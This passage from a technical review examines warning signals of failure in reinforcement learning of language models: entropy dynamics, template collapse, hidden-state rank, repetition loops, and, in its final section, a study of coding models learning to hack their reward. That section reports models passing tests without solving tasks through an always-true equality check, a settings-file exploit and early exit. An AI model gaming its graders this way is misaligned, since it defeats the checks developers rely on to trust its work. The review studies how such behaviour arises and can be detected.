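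Aphale and Liu tried to repair the entropy of the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen copy with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token in its vocabulary. Its entropy rose and its success rate before GRPO jumped to 60%, but its best score during GRPO was 0.214, the worst in the study. They argue that this was the wrong kind of entropy, spread over the whole vocabulary instead of over plausible ways to continue. They may be right, but equal rewards can't explain the failure, because fewer than 2% of groups would have them at a success rate of 60%. This was a single seed, but it shows that a run can fail despite high entropy and plenty of reward differences.

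It is also unclear how similar the answers became in the runs that collapsed. At step 200, in one seed, the most heavily fine-tuned copy solved 2% of problems in one attempt and 17.6% at least once in ten. The second figure is close to the 18.3% expected if every attempt at every problem had an independent 2% chance of success. If the copy had settled on one program for each problem, ten attempts would have done hardly better than one. So although nearly all the programs were wrong, these scores don't show that they were nearly identical. The figure of 85% of groups without a signal was calculated by putting that 2%, measured on separate test problems, into the formula, not by counting groups in training.

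### Collapse with rising entropy

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*. In all four of their main runs, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics problems and on questions that require searching text and tables. The runs collapsed at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600. They date collapse to the step after which the reward falls below half its value within 50 steps and stays there for at least 10 steps.

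To explain the rise, they estimate how much each token's update changes entropy. Let p_j be the probability of token j and H the entropy, and define

c_j = p_j (ln p_j + H)

This is positive for likely tokens and negative for rare ones. Before turning its scores into probabilities, the model gives each possible token a number called a logit. Raising the logit of token j slightly changes entropy by −c_j times the increase, so boosting a likely token lowers entropy and boosting a rare one raises it. A training update raises the logit of a rewarded token s and lowers all logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. Combining the two gives

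change in H ≈ −η ρ A (c_s − Σ p_j c_j)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it.

Take four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so that H is 0.94 nats. With ρ at 1 and an advantage of +1 or −1, the changes, in multiples of the learning rate, are:

| Sampled token | Rewarded | Penalized |
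|---|---|---|
| The likely one (0.7) | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| A rare one (0.1) | +0.38 | −0.38 |

If every token had the same advantage, these effects would cancel on average, because the model samples the more likely token more often (0.7 × 0.163 ≈ 0.3 × 0.381). The change in entropy therefore depends on which tokens are rewarded. Under the same algorithm, entropy falls when the model's most likely tokens tend to succeed, and rises when they tend to fail or when rare tokens succeed.

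The estimate is approximate because it treats each position in the text separately, although all positions share the same weights, and ignores that an updated model will write different text. YSS and colleagues averaged it over the tokens in each update, kept a running total and compared this total with measured entropy up to the point of collapse. Spearman correlations ranged from 0.756 to 0.951. Any two quantities that drift upwards during a run will correlate, so these high values mainly show that the estimate gets the direction right. The total also began to rise at about the same time as measured entropy, so it offers no extra warning.

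Their intervention is much better evidence. They reran the training but discarded every token update that the formula predicted would raise entropy by more than a set amount. All four runs stayed stable for as long as they were plotted. When they also discarded updates predicted to lower entropy, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma on one mathematics dataset, collapse began at about step 250 instead of step 500. The second filter removes more updates than the first, so the benefit of the first can't come simply from training the model less. On the search questions, a looser version of the first filter delayed collapse to about step 700 but did not prevent it, and the same happened with two more seeds.

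This shows that updates that raise entropy help cause this kind of collapse, at least in runs set up to be fragile. GRPO normally clips its updates, so it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by roughly 20% to 30% since the model sampled it. Aphale and Liu set this limit at 28%, while YSS and colleagues picked settings that made collapse likely and let probabilities rise tenfold. With the tenfold limit, the probability of rare tokens that earn a reward can rise very quickly, and the table shows that these tokens raise entropy the most.

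Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found rising entropy with ordinary settings, as well as an earlier signal, a decline in the probability that the model gave to correct answers. They trained search agents based on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they examined most closely, this probability declined slowly from step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, it dropped sharply and the gradients grew out of control. Entropy rose slowly at first and then surged. The slow decline in probability began about 60 steps before the sharp drop, but the researchers identified these phases from the curves afterwards, not with an alarm set in advance.

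The decline occurs because GRPO penalizes the whole attempt when the final answer is wrong, even if the agent started with a good search. By step 140, the first search was correct in about 60% of failed attempts. Repeated penalties on these likely, useful tokens raise entropy, which is consistent with the formula. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for updates that make an acceptable action less likely. A weak version delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it.

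Simple counts did not warn of collapse consistently. In the collapsing runs that Deng and colleagues plotted, answer length and the share of valid searches barely changed as entropy rose. In some of Verma's runs, however, the number of search turns rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

### How both directions can be true

Whether entropy falls or rises depends partly on the training recipe. Tight clipping and rewards for answers the model already favours push entropy down, while loose clipping and penalties for good tokens push it up. Attempts to fix one problem can also cause the other. Verma gave the search agent a bonus for high entropy, but a small bonus failed to stop the decline and a large one made the output incoherent. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) also warns that existing remedies for entropy collapse can set off an "entropy explosion".

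The direction of the change in entropy can also depend on when it is measured. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn extra reward for making accurate predictions. In these runs, entropy fell before the collapse and rebounded after it, so measurements taken only afterward would have shown a rise. The paper also has the best evidence of early warning among these studies. Its alarm triggers when entropy has fallen, the prediction score is at least 0.95 and length has reached 95% of its limit. With thresholds set on four other collapses, the alarm detected three new ones 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Because entropy is only one of the three conditions, these figures don't show how well it would predict collapse alone.

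A fall in entropy can also be healthy. In a later version of Verma's search agent, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 towards 0.64 while accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) offer one explanation in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They found that token entropy is generally higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so a model that succeeds more often will tend to have lower average entropy, even if it still knows as many ways to solve each problem. Across six training objectives and two model sizes, they found that changes in entropy during training did not consistently show which objectives would produce more accurate models. They suggest separately measuring how many distinct correct strategies the model retains.

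Only some of these failures are mode collapse. Falling entropy counts if good alternatives disappear, which researchers can confirm only by checking the answers. Rising entropy is a different failure, because the model's choices become more scattered. Deng and colleagues' agents, for example, ended up writing random, nonsensical tokens. That is better called "reward collapse", and a signal tuned to detect it should not count as a signal of mode collapse.

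### Template collapse

A model can also become repetitive in a way that ordinary entropy measures do not detect. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. The model's reasoning still varies across repeated answers to the same prompt, but it no longer depends on the prompt.

Let X be the prompt and Z the reasoning. Within-prompt entropy, written H(Z|X), measures how much the reasoning varies once the prompt is fixed. Mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. Together they make up the total variety of the reasoning:

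H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the model uses the same four templates equally often for each. Picking one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), so the within-prompt entropy is 2 bits. But seeing a template gives no clue about the prompt, so the mutual information is zero. Other arrangements of the same four prompts give different results:

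| How the model reasons | Within-prompt entropy | Mutual information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four approaches of its own for each prompt | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| The same four templates for every prompt | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| One approach of its own for each prompt | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| One template for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within-prompt entropy can't separate the first row from the second, and total variety can't separate the second from the third.

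Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly over all possible texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by matching reasoning to prompts. They calculate how likely the model would be to write a piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in the batch, then check whether the true prompt gives the highest likelihood. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, and accuracy approaches that level under complete template collapse. A second version subtracts the reasoning's average log-probability under the whole mixture of prompts from its log-probability under the true prompt. Neither version needs another model, but both are approximate, and a fill-in-the-blank template that copies a few details from the prompt could still be easy to match.

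In the paper's training runs, the information measure fell early, clearly before the success rate did, while within-prompt entropy stayed high. The paper plots these curves but doesn't give the lead time in steps. In the runs without the proposed remedy, entropy spiked as the information measure fell. A developer watching only for a drop in entropy would have seen no warning.

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to the same loss of reward differences that drives the entropy loop. When a group's rewards are nearly equal, they contribute almost nothing to the update. But these training recipes also include a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for entropy, which apply regardless of the prompt. In their measurements, the task's part of the gradient grew with the variance of the rewards, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. In their account, the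 model therefore keeps changing in ways unrelated to the question even when rewards are nearly equal. Aphale and Liu used no penalty for moving away from the original model, so in their account a group with equal rewards leaves the model nearly frozen.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. At every step, they ranked the prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained each copy on a different quarter. The information measure fell steadily from 0.95 for the quarter with the most variation to 0.73 for the quarter with the least. Success fell from 21.1% to 11.0% across the same quarters, while entropy followed no clear order. Training mainly on prompts with varied rewards raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% in their main setup, but slightly lowered performance on one navigation task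 under GRPO.

The evidence that the information measure predicts success is weaker. Across runs with different settings, its best version had a modest Spearman correlation of 0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Some individual runs showed the opposite relationship. In one set of Sokoban experiments, choosing prompts by answer length gave the highest matching accuracy (0.91) and the lowest success rate (16%), and the run later collapsed. The most successful run (45%) had the lowest matching accuracy (0.36). These values come from the step where each run performed best, so they don't contradict the early fall in the training curves. But they mean that a developer would learn more from a drop in the measure within one run than from comparing its level across runs.

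## Loss of dimension in hidden states and mode collapse

Entropy describes a model's output. Researchers can also count how many directions the model's hidden states vary along. This number has fallen in models that were working well and risen in models that were not, although a model producing fewer kinds of text would plausibly also pass through fewer kinds of internal state.

### Counting the directions in use

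To compute effective rank, researchers run the model on a fixed set of inputs and collect hidden states from one layer. They then calculate the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of those vectors vary together. Its eigenvalues λ_k give the variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives that direction's share of the variance, p_k, and

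effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

This is the exponential of an entropy, taken over directions instead of tokens. The participation ratio summarises the same shares differently:

participation ratio = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k² = 1 / Σ p_k²

Equal shares across four directions give 4 on both measures. Shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an effective rank of about 1.8 and a participation ratio of about 1.4. The participation ratio is lower because squaring makes the small shares count for less.

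Neither measure depends on the overall size of the variation. A value near 1 means that the hidden states differ along little more than one line, but they may still lie far apart on it. Both measures give little weight to directions with little variance, although these directions can matter. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten directions with the most variance from the hidden states of OLMo-2 7B. Its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.155.

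Effective rank also changes substantially in healthy training. In the OLMo-2 and Pythia model families, Li and colleagues found that it fell quickly at the start of pretraining, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. The models got better at questions that depend on long stretches of text during the second decline, so a falling rank alone is not a sign of failure.

After pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and on preferences raised the rank, while reinforcement learning lowered it and made answers less varied. The reinforcement learning result fits the idea that fewer directions mean fewer kinds of output. Fine-tuning fits this idea less well, because Jang and colleagues found that OLMo-2's outputs strayed further from the requested distribution at every stage of post-training. Neither study measured both quantities, so the results only hint that outputs can narrow while rank rises.

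Changes in rank also depend on which inputs and layers are measured. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model learned to predict time series. Its average effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 as its perplexity on text rose. On time series, the rank fell only moderately, and the middle layers gained rank while the early and late ones lost it.

### Shrinking entropy and movement over generations of training

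Zhang's runs, which trained small models on their own stories, also tested whether internal measures change before validation scores do. At each generation, Zhang ran the model on 2,000 fixed prompts and recorded its average entropy. He also averaged the hidden states from the second-to-last layer into one vector, z, and measured how far it had moved since the previous generation, g − 1:

movement = |z_g − z_(g−1)|² / |z_(g−1)|²

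Both measures shrank in the collapsing runs. The second does not measure dimension, because averaging 2,000 prompts into one vector discards the spread between them. Zhang leaves effective rank to future work. Movement would also shrink in a healthy model as its training converged.

Zhang dates the warning to the first generation in which entropy falls below half its starting value, and also considers movement when entropy alone is ambiguous. The median warning came at generation 4 and the median visible collapse at generation 6. Zhang reports that the warning came first in all five runs, but the reported quartiles imply that at least one warning came no earlier than the collapse. The middle half of the warnings ran from generation 4 to 6, while the middle half of the collapses all fell at generation 6.

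The GPT-2 experiment shows how much the lead depends on the definition of collapse. These are the values for the run without real text:

| Generation | Entropy on fixed inputs (nats) | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 |

For two generations entropy fell while perplexity improved, so a developer watching only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better. But an alarm set at half the starting entropy would not have gone off until generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its best value. Zhang defines visible collapse as five times the best perplexity, which the model reached at generation 7, three generations after the entropy alarm. An alarm set at twice the best perplexity would have given the same lead. A more sensitive entropy threshold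 would warn sooner, but the run with 10% real text already crossed the existing one at generation 2 and then recovered.

Zhang also tested whether collapse becomes harder to reverse. He took four checkpoints from one run and trained each for a while on a mixture containing some real text. Lower perplexity means a better recovery:

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
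|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

This run does not show that recovery gets harder during the silent period. The checkpoint from generation 4, the median time of the warning, recovered better than the one from generation 2 under all three treatments. Later checkpoints recovered less well under the weakest treatment, but this difficulty appeared only at generation 6, when collapse was usually visible.

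Acting on the signal prevented collapse, though the signal's timing probably wasn't the reason. Zhang's controller multiplied the planned share of synthetic text by the square of the ratio of the previous generation's entropy to its starting value, with a minimum multiplier of 0.2. If entropy had fallen to 70% of its starting value, the controller would roughly halve the share. None of the five controlled runs collapsed. Their final perplexity averaged 11.9, compared with 10.9 for a fixed share of 27%, the controller's own average, and 11.6 when the controller's adjustments were shuffled into random order. The benefit therefore seems to come from using less synthetic text. Zhang fairly replies that nobody would know the right fixed share in advance, but a round 50% also prevented collapse, with a perplexity of 13.7.

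### Confinement within a single answer

A fixed model can also lose variety while it writes one long text, by repeating a sentence or reusing a template with one word changed. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, argue that when this happens, the model's internal state has become trapped in a region with few dimensions. Such repetition is narrower than the mode collapse in the lighthouse stories, because a model can write a thousand similar stories without repeating itself within any of them. A measure that detects repetition within one answer may therefore miss sameness across answers.

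Du and Tanaka-Ishii track the correlation dimension of the text's trajectory, treating the full list of next-token log-probabilities at each step as a point. They count the pairs of points closer together than a distance ε and see how the count changes with ε. Halving ε divides the count by 2 if the points fill a line, by 4 if they fill a plane, and by 2^d in dimension d. They treat a text as collapsed if its dimension drops to 8 or below. At dimension 8, halving ε would leave 1 close pair in 256. They compute this measure from the model's outputs, but their remedy acts inside the network.

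As a model writes, its attention layers store a key and a value for each earlier token. The key determines how much weight the token gets in later computations, and the value is the content that gets weighted. The method damps persistent patterns in the values in three steps:

1. For different directions in the stored values, it estimates the correlation between one token and the next. A correlation near 1 means that this component hardly changes as the text continues.
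2. It selects the directions with a correlation above 0.8, up to a maximum of eight.
3. It removes about 70% of those components from the newest values and less from older ones, with the strength halving roughly every 138 tokens back.

The keys stay as they were, because changing them would disturb the attention weights. Applying the damping every ten tokens was enough.

In the main tests, Qwen3-4B-Base continued a text about the philosopher Heidegger. At a temperature of 0.7 (lower temperatures make sampling less random), the share of 1,000-token continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. For 4,000-token continuations at a temperature of 1.0, the share rose from 6% to 99%. In other tests, Du and Tanaka-Ishii kept entropy constant by adjusting the temperature at every step. They report stable text at entropies as low as 0.8 nats per step, while standard decoding typically collapsed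 near 2.0.

Damping made the output more stable, but 67% of texts at 1.0 nats still collapsed, compared with 95% without damping. The researchers had other models grade the writing and found no significant loss of quality, but they graded only texts that had not collapsed, written at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. These grades don't show that the text at 0.8 nats was good.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the persistent directions help cause collapse, because damping the same number of random directions with the same strength worked less well. Collapse also occurred while entropy stayed constant, so it doesn't require falling entropy. One weakness is that the main results use correlation dimension to decide which texts collapsed, so they partly show that the method preserves the property it was designed to preserve.

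The evidence about timing is much weaker. In one example, correlation dimension dropped sharply as the text became trapped, while the share of distinct word pairs fell only after the repetition was obvious. In a run without damping, the strongest correlation in the stored values rose towards 1 around the onset of collapse, and the second strongest fell towards 0. But the strongest correlation was already close to 1 in most layers during normal writing, so a high value alone would be a poor warning sign. Du and Tanaka-Ishii did not measure lead times or false alarms.

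Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, did measure them for reasoning models that get stuck repeating statements. They trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text. As the model writes, they average the last-layer hidden states over each sentence i, compute the classifier's score x_i and keep a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

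Here r is the average score in text without loops. The total grows only if scores stay above r, and the alarm goes off when the total remains above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of loops before any word-for-word repetition, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. In the plotted examples, entropy dropped abruptly at the loop's onset, so it gave no early warning.

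The false-alarm rate was 24% to 34%, which would be a problem in ordinary use. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops on 6% of questions in SuperGPQA, a broad graduate-level benchmark. If the detector worked as well there as in the main test, it would raise about 44 early true alarms and 226 false ones per 1,000 answers.

The detector may also be picking up a loop that has already begun rather than predicting one, because Duan and colleagues found that models repeat the same ideas in different words before they repeat themselves exactly. They also found a surge of words such as "But" and "Wait" just before repetition. Counting those words would be a natural, simpler check, but they compared the detector only with a version of itself that triggered after a single sentence.

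### Whether rank falls before performance does

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, measured effective rank in models that reinforcement learning had damaged. They trained a Qwen3-VL agent with 4 billion parameters to click and type its way through simple web tasks, varying the learning rate. Then they ran the finished models on 1,999 identical inputs and compared the hidden states at layer 35:

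| 4B model | Task success | Effective rank | Top prediction same as before GRPO | Output entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.1% | 9.2 | 100% | about 0.01 |
| Low learning rate | 52.7% | 10.1 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Middle learning rate | 33.3% | 1.2 | 7–50% | 7.2–10.3 |
| High learning rate | 0% | 13.9 | 0% | 0.17–9.04 |

An alarm triggered by a drop in rank would have flagged the moderately damaged models but missed the ones that failed completely. Some of the failed models wrote scattered nonsense, while others put nearly all their probability on one token. The latter are the closest to mode collapse, yet their rank did not drop.

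Effective rank measures how a model's hidden states vary across inputs, whereas entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token after one input. In the middle row, the damaged models' hidden states varied along roughly one direction, but their next-token probabilities were extremely spread out. This resembles template collapse, in which reasoning varies but stops depending on the prompt, although Gan and colleagues did not measure mutual information.

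At 8 billion parameters, rank no longer tracked behavior. Two middle learning rates cut the rank from 13.6 to below 2, but the model's top prediction still matched the original model's on 78% and 95% of inputs. The highest learning rate raised the rank to 19.6 and changed every top prediction.

To find the cause in the 4B model, Gan and colleagues restored parts of the original weights in a moderately damaged copy. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, restoring the attention weights raised success from 11% to 37%, and restoring the MLP weights (the other main part of each layer) raised it to 40%. Restoring randomly chosen weights gave 19% on average. The embedding weights had changed the most, but restoring them gave only 14%. These tests locate the damage in the weights, but they don't show that low rank caused the failure because they didn't alter rank separately.

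Gan and colleagues tracked success through training but measured rank only at single checkpoints, so it is unknown whether rank changed before, with or after performance. In one damaged run, success was 50.9% after the first round and then fell to between 35% and 40%.

Better data on timing comes from outside language models. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) logged effective rank throughout 612 reinforcement learning runs in which small networks controlled simulated robots (*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*). These networks estimate future reward, and the estimates can grow out of control. In 24 closely logged failures, the estimates began to drift from their baseline a median of 6,310 steps before the run had to stop. Rank drifted from its baseline in only 14 of the 24, a median of 500 steps after the estimates did.

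Rank still had some predictive value. By step 15,000 of 80,000, its fall from its peak after learning began predicted later failure with an AUROC of 0.79 on one task and 0.94 on another. The early growth of the estimates, which the training software calculates anyway, scored 0.78 and 0.98. On a third task, however, networks kept learning even though they lost much of their rank and more than three-quarters of their units became inactive. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), an earlier study of game-playing agents, by contrast found low rank around an irrecoverable collapse in performance.

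### The argument that abrupt collapse gives no warning

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This "critical slowing down" usually makes successive measurements more alike and increases their variance, according to *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which applies the idea to electricity networks. Researchers have looked for these signs in ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures. Truong and Truong (2025) argue in *Entropy Collapse* that these signs will not appear before the collapse of a model that learns from its own output.

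Their argument uses a simple model with N possible outputs. If P(s) is the current probability of output s, the next generation's probability is

(1 − β) P(s)^α / Σ P^α + β/N

The sum is over all outputs, α is the strength of the feedback, and β is the share of fresh material, which is spread evenly over all outputs. When α is above 1, common outputs become more probable and rare ones less probable. An even spread is stable only while α is below 1/(1 − β), which is 1.003 for N = 50 and β = 0.003. Just past that threshold, the model jumps to a state where one output has 82% of the probability, and entropy drops from 3.91 to 1.18 nats. Truong and Truong argue that, because the change is abrupt, recovery times and variance stay finite up to the threshold and give no warning.

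The paper's own stability calculation contradicts its claim about recovery times. Each generation, a small departure from the even spread is multiplied by (1 − β)α, a factor that reaches 1 at the threshold. When the factor is 0.9, a disturbance halves in about 7 generations; at 0.99 it takes 69, and at 0.999 it takes 693. This increase in recovery time near a threshold is called critical slowing down, and it can occur even when the system then changes abruptly.

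A better argument supports a weaker version of their conclusion. In their experiments with a tiny transformer, both the varied and the collapsed state were stable between 97% and 100% of the threshold, so chance could push the model into collapse before it reached the threshold. At 97%, a disturbance would take about 23 generations to halve, which is longer than Zhang's whole GPT-2 experiment. A developer might never have enough data to notice that recovery was slowing.

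The theory fits self-training best. Truong and Truong show that sampling at temperature T and retraining perfectly on the result gives α = 1/T. Zhang sampled stories at a temperature of 0.7, so α was about 1.43, and planned synthetic shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100%. If the real text counts as fresh material, the thresholds for those shares are 4, 2, 1.33 and 1. The runs would then have crossed the threshold at the third generation, when it dropped from 2 to 1.33, with no gradual approach during which warnings could be sought. This comparison is rough because real stories are not spread evenly over all possible outputs.

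Even in this theory, collapse takes time once it starts. Suppose two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the model trains only on its own output at a temperature of 0.7. The more common word rises to 64%, 70%, 77%, 84% and 92% over the next five generations, and entropy falls with each one. Zhang's entropy signal can therefore detect a collapse that is under way but not yet severe, even if nothing warns of the threshold itself.

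The other cases fall outside the theory's assumptions. In Du and Tanaka-Ishii's experiments, the weights never change, and the feedback comes from the text already written. The rising correlation they found in the stored values resembles critical slowing down, but it appeared around the onset of collapse and not clearly before it. In GRPO, an output gains probability by earning more reward than the others in its group, while the theory assumes that outputs gain probability by being common. The alarm in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* went off before GRPO collapses. It relied only partly on entropy and did not test for slower recovery, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but it is evidence against extending the "no warning" conclusion to reinforcement learning.

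## What a model learns before it starts hacking its reward

Entropy and effective rank describe a model's behavior as a whole, so a change in either is not a specific warning of reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues looked for something more specific. They measured what their coding models learned while hacking was still rare. They call the result PRIME, after the initials of their paper's title (it has nothing to do with the company Prime Intellect). PRIME is an ability with three parts:

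- correctness self-assessment, which is judging whether a program solves the task;
- grader recognition, which is predicting whether an imperfect grader would accept the program;
- exploit reasoning, which is explaining how a program could pass the grader without solving the task.

A full answer for an AlwaysEqual program would be that it doesn't sort the list but would still pass the tests, because its equality check always returns true.

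### Three ways to measure the ability

The first measurement uses the chain of thought the model writes while solving a problem. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read it and rate each part of the ability from 0 to 5. For exploit reasoning, a vague mention of a trick scores 1, and a specific mechanism with most of its steps scores 4. This method can only detect what the model writes down.

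For the second measurement, the researchers question the model directly. At every checkpoint, they show it the same problems with the same finished programs. They ask whether each program solves the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass despite failing the task. The model sees no test results and none of its earlier reasoning. The same two judges score its answers, and a score of 4 or more counts as high. The judges agreed on 94% of these high-or-low labels, and human checkers agreed with the judges on 92%.

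The direct questions also provide the warning score. This joint score is the share of hacked programs in the fixed set for which the model scores at least 4 on all three parts. If the model did so for 35 of 100 hacked programs, the joint score would be 0.35.

The third measurement uses the hidden-state directions introduced earlier, which Beigi and colleagues call concept vectors. There is one for each part of the ability:

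v = average hidden state before high-scoring answers − average hidden state before low-scoring answers

They then project other hidden states onto v to measure how far each one lies in that direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v would be (2, 0), and a new state of (2.5, 4) would project to 2.5. The second number has no effect because the two averages don't differ on it. Beigi and colleagues built their vectors from the checkpoint at step 200 and applied them unchanged to earlier checkpoints.

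### The order in which the parts appeared

The three parts appeared one after another, and all of them came before sustained hacking:

| Event | Step, by direct questions | Step, by hidden states | Steps before sustained hacking, by direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 27 | 22 | 137 |
| Grader recognition | 47 | 43 | 117 |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | 96 | 61 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 | – | – |

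For the direct questions, the researchers date each part to the step where its score passes 0.25. The joint score rises later because it requires all three parts for the same program, so its lead is only about 40 steps.

The chain of thought left out about a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked. The three parts seem to be partly separate abilities. Exploit reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.58 with grader recognition but only 0.28 with correctness self-assessment. Adjusting for the checkpoint, program length and several other factors reduced these to 0.39 and 0.12.

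In the first stage, correctness self-assessment, the model learns to give a clear verdict on whether its program works. The scoring rules give a 4 for a clear verdict even if it is wrong. Correctness self-assessment passed its threshold at step 27, but at step 40 the model's reasoning still defended 82% of the hacked programs as correct solutions and acknowledged only 11% as incorrect. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged 74% as incorrect.

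Ordinary coding practice could plausibly also teach a model to give clear verdicts, so the 137-step lead is weak evidence that hacking is coming. The joint score is less affected, because a model can hardly explain how a program passes despite failing the task while also calling it correct.

### Forecasting from a quiet checkpoint

Sustained hacking began sooner when the joint score was higher. It started within about 20 steps after a score of 0.55, within about 40 steps after 0.35, and more than 60 steps after 0.15.

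Both the joint score and the hack rate rise during training, however, so the score might only repeat what the hack rate already shows. To check, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before onset and grouped them by current hack rate and joint score. They then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Middle joint score | High joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
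| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that had high scores but hacked less than 5% of the time reached a hack rate of 37%, compared with only 25% for checkpoints that had low scores but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that the score adds information to the hack rate, since a developer who watched only the hack rate would have worried about the wrong checkpoints.

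The comparison holds the current hack rate roughly constant, but not the training step. High-scoring checkpoints probably come from later in training, when onset is closer, so the training step might explain part of the difference. The recent trend in the hack rate might also explain some of it, since a checkpoint that has just risen from 1% to 4% differs from one that has stayed at 4%. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model, so 200 checkpoints provide far fewer than 200 independent tests.

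Researchers can also forecast the onset of hacking from records of behavior, without using questions or hidden states. Deng and colleagues, who recorded the 325 LeetCode runs, built a simulator that tracks only how often a model's answers to each problem are correct, hacked or neither. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model before those runs began. The simulator's estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of eight training recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same problems, which a developer may not have. The two studies' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, but a resource-intensive internal signal should have to predict onset better than this kind of forecast does.

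### What happened when the reward changed

The copies that Beigi and colleagues made at about step 180, when the hack rate was already 40%, started with a joint score of 0.74. The researchers did not tell the models that their rewards had changed.

Three copies of the model each had a different exploit left open and the other two closed. Hacking shifted to the open exploit, which accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy. After 60 steps, the hack rate was 61% with AlwaysEqual open, 54% with the settings file and 49% with quitting early. Reasoning about the open exploit rose 12, 15 and 17 steps before its use did. These leads are shorter than the original 40 steps, probably because the models had already learned to hack.

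Another copy received the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its joint score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the exploitable reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Beigi and colleagues suggest that the model hacked again so quickly because it had kept the underlying ability, but its starting hack rate of 3% could also explain the speed. At that rate, 39% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one hack for training to reinforce. Similarly, in Prime Intellect's experiments with planted words, a word that began in 1.56% of stories reached half of them in 18 steps. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a model that also hacks 3% of the time but has a low joint score.

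A score above 0.7 had previously meant that sustained hacking was imminent or under way, but the gold-reward copy stayed above 0.7 for 80 steps while hardly hacking. The score measures whether a model can explain the exploits, so it predicts hacking only while training still rewards them. A developer who has repaired the reward should therefore expect false alarms.

With random rewards, the joint score fell over 70 steps from 0.74 to about 0.15, which is roughly the level of an honest model. Continued training alone therefore doesn't raise the score. Random rewards might also have lowered the score by making the model worse at explaining code in general.

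In other models too, greater ability did not always mean more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished with the highest joint score in Beigi and colleagues' comparison, 0.82, and hacked 48% of the time. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored slightly lower, 0.78, but hacked 65% of the time. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time. A model may need some of this ability to hack often, but a threshold set on one model may not suit another.

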